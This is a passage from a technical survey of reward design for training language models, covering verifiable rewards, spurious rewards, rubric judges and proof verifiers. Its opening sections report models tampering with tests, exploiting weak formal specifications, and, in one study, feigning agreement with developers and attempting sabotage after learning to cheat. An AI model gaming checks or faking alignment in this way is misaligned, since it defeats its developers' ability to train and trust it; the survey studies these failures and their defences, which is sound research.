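The danger is greater if the policy can alter the tests or the program that runs them, because that trick works on every task. In one set of experiments, two of eight runs that used only reinforcement learning came to rely on it, in 80 to 90% of rollouts at the peak. With another model, Phi-4-mini, the rate reached 99.9% and the share of problems legitimately solved fell to 1.2%. Phi-4-mini's first attempts at tampering failed and became rarer, but tampering later returned and succeeded, so a developer who checked only the early part of the run would have seen nothing alarming.

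Even an exact check can be gamed. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do. The share of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its programs after feedback from the verifier. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller gain that depended less on weak specifications.

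Logic puzzles have produced a similar failure. A checker tested whether a model had labelled a list of examples correctly, as a proxy for whether it had discovered the rule behind them. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels without stating a rule.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model general knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra training documents or its prompt. They then applied reinforcement learning on a selection of coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in settings with no tests to pass. It feigned agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and attempted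 sabotage when working as a coding agent.

Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat-style evaluations, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable. With the last, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the shortcuts themselves than from the model learning to do something that appeared to be forbidden. The researchers chose the tasks and gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study shows that the effect can occur but not how often ordinary training produces it.

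### Gains from random rewards

If the accuracy of a reward matters so much, a reward with no information in it should teach nothing. Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards and tested it on 500 MATH problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training:

| A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
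|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| It matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one.

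Rulin Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions containing code to 95.6%. Starting every answer with a statement that the model would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

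Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, and the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping. The rewards themselves don't favour right answers, because if most rewarded answers are right, so are most penalized ones, and the average advantage is zero. With a clip range of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 has bounds of 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper bound has no effect on a token this likely, as DAPO's developers had pointed out. But if random updates push the token below 0.68, clipping discards further decreases and keeps increases. A token at 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 and can hit either, so the two effects roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens likelier, and for this model those included the tokens of a good problem-solving method. When Rulin Shao and colleagues switched clipping off,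 the reliable gain disappeared, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark from May 2025, after the Qwen models were released, Qwen completed none of the problems.

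They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers and the random one was all or nothing. However, Rulin Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, which is also newer than the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

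Part of the gain was not an improvement in reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without its official chat template, and that much of the apparent progress on MATH after training only brought the model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the same complaint about a series of papers, beginning with *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the original gets with a standard prompt.

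These explanations are compatible, because clipping can make either a memorized answer or a habit more likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues from the model's internal workings that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. Memorized mathematics tests can't fully explain the gains, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, and that model almost never wrote code on either.

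The findings weaken much other research, because Qwen2.5 models were the standard choice for RLVR experiments in 2025. DAPO, VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero all started from one. Their results on the 2024 AIME are also less reliable than they looked, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of a fifth of that year's problems from the first 60%, but none of the 2025 problems. A gain of a few points by such a model on that benchmark may have little to do with the reward.

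### Exact match against partial credit

A perfectly accurate reward can still be a poor teacher if the policy rarely earns it. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, studied this with an 800-million-parameter Qwen model that searches Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several linked facts. One version of the reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for shared words, using the F1 score, where $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

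$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1. But "Pierre Curie" scores 0.5 on F1, so partial credit for words also rewards some wrong answers. A third version used F1 but gave any answer in the right format at least 0.1.

They trained the model three times with each reward and averaged exact-match accuracy over seven benchmarks:

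| Reward | Accuracy | Range over three runs | Searches cut off without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.249–0.301 | 22.8% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.283–0.318 | 12.7% |
| F1 with a minimum for format | 0.307 | 0.292–0.322 | 5.0% |

The untrained model scored 0.092. The exact-match reward came last in every set of runs, even though the test also measured exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that it too often gave every answer in a group the same reward, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. Early in training, about 4.6% of answers matched exactly, and at that rate 79% of groups of five contain no match. An F1 reward still gives a near miss a higher score than a completely wrong answer. They did not record how often rewards within a group were identical, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

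The last column of the table, which covers the questions that need several facts, suggests that the exact-match model's main problem was failing to finish its search. When it did finish, its answers were about as good as the others'. A wrong answer and no answer both earned it 0, so its training did less to reward finishing.

The evidence against exact match is only suggestive. If the three rewards were equally good, the same one would still come last in all three sets of runs 11% of the time by chance. Exact match also caught up in one of the sets when training continued. Larger groups might have helped as much as partial credit, since at the same success rate only 47% of groups of 16 would contain no match. In a study of search agents with at least 3 billion parameters, exact match did better than F1 at first. Policies trained on F1 stopped giving answers, and F1 overtook exact match only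 after a penalty was added. Partial credit seems most useful for a weak policy at the start of training, which is the situation CodeRL designed its graded scores for.

### Defences

Developers can reduce false rejections by adding a second verifier, as in Huang and colleagues' hybrid. A verifier that outputs only a verdict is harder to fool. When Huang and colleagues trained against one, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Developers can also defend against gaming by comparing the reward with scores from a judge that the policy is not training against, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. At each checkpoint they used it to score answers to 1,000 training questions, and a widening gap between the two scores revealed the gaming before benchmark results alone could have explained it.

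Other researchers correct the reward for the checker's errors. If the error rates are known, the adjusted reward $(r - e_A)/\Delta$ has the correct average for both right and wrong answers. This correction has no effect under standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, removing any constant shift or scaling. A useful correction has to change the relative weight of different responses or questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers, estimates the false-rejection rate from the results, and adjusts the policy gradient to account for it.

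None of these corrections helps much against an exploit, because the error rate changes as the policy learns to use the exploit. For code, the more direct defences are to keep the tests and the scoring program where the policy cannot edit them, and to remove tasks that a wrong program can pass. Tan removed such tasks, and DeepSeek had earlier selected tests that catch wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* found that researchers have tried most defences against only one kind of error, so a method that handles random noise well may offer no protection against a policy that has found an exploit.

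## Preference rewards alongside checked rewards, 2025–2026

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone but added reward models for R1, and later developers have continued to combine the two. The learned part of the reward has since changed more than the checked part. In several systems, language models that grade a response against written criteria have replaced reward models that output a single number.

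### The last 400 steps of R1

R1's final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward as a sum:

$$r = r_{\text{reasoning}} + r_{\text{general}} + r_{\text{language}}$$

Responses to reasoning questions receive a rule-based reward, and responses to general prompts receive a score from a reward model. Both also receive a bonus that increases with the share of the reasoning written in the target language. GRPO compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt, so the rule-based rewards and reward-model scores don't have to be on the same scale.

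One of two reward models scored each response to a general prompt. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and matched the lengths of winners and losers, so that the model would not learn to prefer long answers. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. It scores the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scores only the final answer.

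DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, to limit reward hacking. At 512 responses per step, those steps produced about 205,000 responses, some of them to reasoning questions. InstructGPT's whole run produced 256,000.

| Benchmark | After the first SFT | After RL on reasoning | After the second SFT | After the final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
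| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

ArenaHard and AlpacaEval use a GPT-4 model to compare answers to open-ended prompts. Reinforcement learning on reasoning hardly changed R1's scores on these benchmarks, and the final stage raised them by 17 and 25 points, so the preference rewards probably caused most of the gain. We can't be sure, because the table has no checkpoint from just before the last 400 steps. The ArenaHard score also overstates R1's quality, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the helpfulness model's training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, and the model therefore learned something close to the benchmark's standard.

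Human votes are better evidence that people liked the result. Visitors to the site Chatbot Arena compare anonymous models and vote on them. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the site's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

### Together, in turn or apart

The Qwen team at Alibaba kept more of RLHF than DeepSeek did. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general stage of reinforcement learning, separate from the one for reasoning, with three kinds of reward:

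1. Rules check instruction following and format.
2. For questions with a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the reference and scores the response.
3. For everything else, a reward model trained on human preferences gives a single score, as in InstructGPT.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, and used their output as training data for the final model. It then moved to a single stage of GRPO covering reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because a model trained on one kind of task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Reasoning and agent tasks have rule-based rewards. General tasks are scored by a generative reward model, a language model that gives its judgement as text, using a separate rubric, or list of criteria for a good response, for each prompt.

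This joint training ran for thousands of steps, and post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, compared with less than 2% for reinforcement learning in InstructGPT. DeepSeek also kept the KL penalty, with a different strength for each domain, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

The French company Mistral uses the two kinds of reward one after the other. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the model first trains on mathematics, code and visual questions with known answers, and then on general chat, instruction following and open-ended reasoning. In the general stage, a language model judges each response against a rubric, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the response meets. Mistral reports that this stage improved chat and instruction following, and maintained or sometimes improved scores in science and mathematics.

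By 2026, DeepSeek had dropped joint reinforcement learning again. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialists, each trained with SFT and then GRPO on rewards suited to its domain. More than ten of these specialists then teach one final model through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and training minimizes its divergence from the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ on those responses:

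$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

RLHF's penalty uses the same kind of divergence to keep the policy near a frozen model, but here the student is trained to match the frozen models. Earlier versions of the method optimized this objective with a policy gradient, using $\log(\pi_{E_i}/\pi_\theta)$ as each token's advantage. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the specialist gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. Each token gets its own signal, whereas a checker gives one score for the whole response. Estimates from single sampled tokens are noisy, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary.

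| Model | Checked rewards | Learned rewards | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics, code, science, logic | Helpfulness and safety reward models | Together, for the last 400 steps |
| Qwen3 | Reasoning, instruction following, format | A judge with a reference answer; a preference reward model | A reasoning stage and a general stage |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning and agent tasks | A generative reward model with rubrics | Together, in one stage |
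| Ministral 3 | Mathematics, code and visual questions with known answers | A judge with rubrics | In turn, general tasks last |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are easy to verify | The policy itself as judge, with rubrics | In separate specialists, then distillation |

The use of human feedback has declined more than the use of learned rewards. A language model chose the preferred response in each of R1's preference pairs, and DeepSeek-V4 needed only a small set of human annotations. Qwen3 is the closest of these systems to original RLHF because it uses a reward model fitted to human preferences.

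### From a checklist to an advantage

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out how a rubric becomes a reward. Each prompt has $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$. A language model decides whether the response meets each one, so $c_j$ is 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks.

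One question in their medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. GPT-4o turned such reference answers into rubrics and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively during training.

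The table applies this rubric, slightly shortened, to four invented responses. Response A works out 780 and recommends 150 without explaining why. B meets every criterion in the rubric. C works out 780 and recommends giving all of it. D recommends 150 and shows no working.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
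| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Weights earned, out of 5.3** | | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
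| **Reward** | | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +0.33 | +1.49 | −0.98 | −0.84 |

The average reward is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so A's advantage is (0.68 − 0.59) / 0.27, or +0.33 before rounding. If a checker tested only for the number 150, A, B and D would each have an advantage of +0.58 and C would have −1.73. The rubric trains the policy to prefer a full explanation, but it barely separates a risky dose from a safe dose given without working.

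Small decisions by the judge can reverse that order. C never gives the lower dose, but it does show its calculation, so a lenient judge might pass it on the fourth criterion. C's advantage would then be −0.69 and D's −1.07, so the update would discourage D's safe dose more than C's risky one.

Rubric scores can also affect training less than checked rewards when a developer uses both. DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the group average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so groups whose rewards vary more produce larger updates. Rewards for a checked question that the policy solves half the time have a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly twice the 0.27 for the rubric scores in this example, and the updates would be nearly twice as large.

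### How much the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in separate runs on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 responses to each prompt. Besides the weighted sum, they tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Compared with asking for the same score without a rubric, it gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and of 7% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond.

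A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
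| Judge with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric written without one help about equally, and a rubric based on the reference helps more. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric scored 32.0% and the reference answer 31.7%, a difference too small to support their claim that the rubric clearly beats the reference. Weighting the criteria by importance mattered little. In another test, rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% and full rubrics 37.2%. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked worse than writing criteria for each one.

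GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also scored the main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to produce what this judge favors would score higher on both. The GPQA result is more reliable because those questions have answer keys, but the gain was much smaller. No baseline used a reward model trained on preference pairs, so the experiment shows that rubrics improve a language-model judge but not whether they beat standard RLHF.

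### Learned verifiers for proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs, which are hard to check, out of R1's training. Later in 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to judge them and used its scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs. Zhihong Shao had also led the original DeepSeekMath project. The method works as follows:

1. Collect 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and have a model write solutions. Experts score a sample of these: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
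2. Train a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then give a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier earns $1 - |s' - s|$.
3. Have experts grade the verifier's analyses, and train a meta-verifier to predict those grades. Multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
4. Train the proof writer with the verifier's score as its reward.

Without the meta-verifier, the verifier could guess that a proof was bad, invent an error and still earn the full reward. With it, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier itself rated the analyses, so the true gain in quality may be smaller.

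Shao and colleagues also noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the writer gives itself $s'$ and the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment $m$, the reward for a response in the right format is

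$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A writer with a fundamentally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that it fails and explaining the flaws accurately, and 0 for claiming success. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1.

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used meta-verification to confirm the reported errors. A proof received the lowest score given by any analysis if enough of the analyses giving that score were confirmed. If no analysis found a real error, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human labelling. The R1 team had objected to the resources needed to retrain a reward model to keep up with the policy, but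 DeepSeek accepted that requirement for proofs.

The model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a comparison, but its developers used their own verifier to grade the answers, so the lead is hard to trust. The competition results are much better evidence because experts graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

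These scores relied on a search that could generate about 8,000 proofs per problem and used repeated verification to select among them. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues had begun to favour wrong solutions beyond about 400 candidates. DeepSeek's verifier still worked with far more candidates, although the evidence comes from only 24 problems across three competitions. DeepSeek then used the same data and reward method in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 trained only on reasoning.

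### What checked training does to earlier alignment

When developers apply RLVR to a finished assistant, the training could damage its preference and safety tuning without the checker registering it.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured the damage in four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on mathematics or programming, with SFT or with GRPO and a checker, and tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, bias and willingness to accept correction. With four models, that makes 60 comparisons for each method:

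| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Comparisons equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Comparisons with a clear shift | 18 | 3 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

SFT raised about as many scores as it lowered, with gains of up to 18 points and losses of up to 26. RLVR produced three clear shifts, all in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but invented facts about non-existent things much more often. The figures average each model's mathematics and programming versions, so opposite changes may partly cancel out.

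The KL penalty may explain part of the difference. Elcock and colleagues say their RLVR runs used one to keep the model close to the original, and adding such a penalty to SFT reduced the damage from SFT. In more detailed measurements on two models, the average change under SFT fell from 4.68 points to 2.29 at β = 0.5. RLVR still preserved more than that, perhaps because it trains on the model's own responses, while SFT trains on someone else's. The study doesn't separate the two causes, so it provides little evidence that RLVR would preserve as much without a KL penalty.

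Larger models show a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning on reasoning left R1's ArenaHard and IFEval scores roughly unchanged, and RLVR changed the three Tülu models' safety scores by less than two points. The result was much worse in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, where the model had learned to cheat on the tests. So RLVR seems to preserve most earlier alignment when the policy gets its rewards without cheating, and a flawed checker can do far more harm than the ordinary drift that Elcock and colleagues measured.

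### Whether RLHF's old problems return

The R1 team objected to neural reward models because policies learn to hack them. The same objection applies to a judge with a rubric, since the judge is still a neural network. Rubrics also list only what their writer thought of, so a policy can meet every criterion and get something else wrong, much as the Tülu models satisfied a constraint at the expense of the rest of the instruction.

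Defenders of the newer rewards reply that criteria and references leave the policy less to exploit. A preference model has to rate a whole response, so it can learn to favour length or formatting. A judge with a rubric answers narrower questions. *AutoRule* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no verdict on each rule is less prone to error than a fine-grained score, and so less open to hacking. Its own reward, however, is

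$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i + r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $s_i$ is the verdict on rule $i$ and $r_\phi$ is an ordinary reward model. The rules can contribute at most 1. If the reward model's scores vary by more than that, a policy can gain more by exploiting them than by following every rule.

A reference answer limits the judge in a different way, by reducing its task to comparing the response with that answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter verifier for this and can use the probability of its first output token as a graded reward, which reflects the verifier's uncertainty. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, applies an exact check first and uses a learned score, mapped to a value between 0 and 1, only when a response doesn't match the reference. This combination improved the policy more than the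 exact check or the reward model alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a similar result for training on checked questions and rubric-scored ones together.

Reference answers help a judge, but a policy can still learn to fool it, as happened with the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues. Gunjal and colleagues show that rubrics make judges more accurate, especially small ones, but that verifier was also accurate on ordinary responses and was still fooled. DeepSeekMath-V2 offers better evidence that this problem can be contained, because its verifier kept learning from the policy's newest proofs and human experts graded the results.

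DeepSeek-V4's approach is the riskiest, since the same network writes responses and judges them. Its developers train both skills together and argue that the model's reasoning ability makes its scores robust, but they give no figures to support this. Shao and colleagues had found that a model tends to approve its own flawed proofs unless training rewards it for finding the flaws. In their experiment, a separate verifier could supply that reward. A model that judges its own responses may overlook the same errors when judging as when writing, so its developers need people or an independent judge to detect them.
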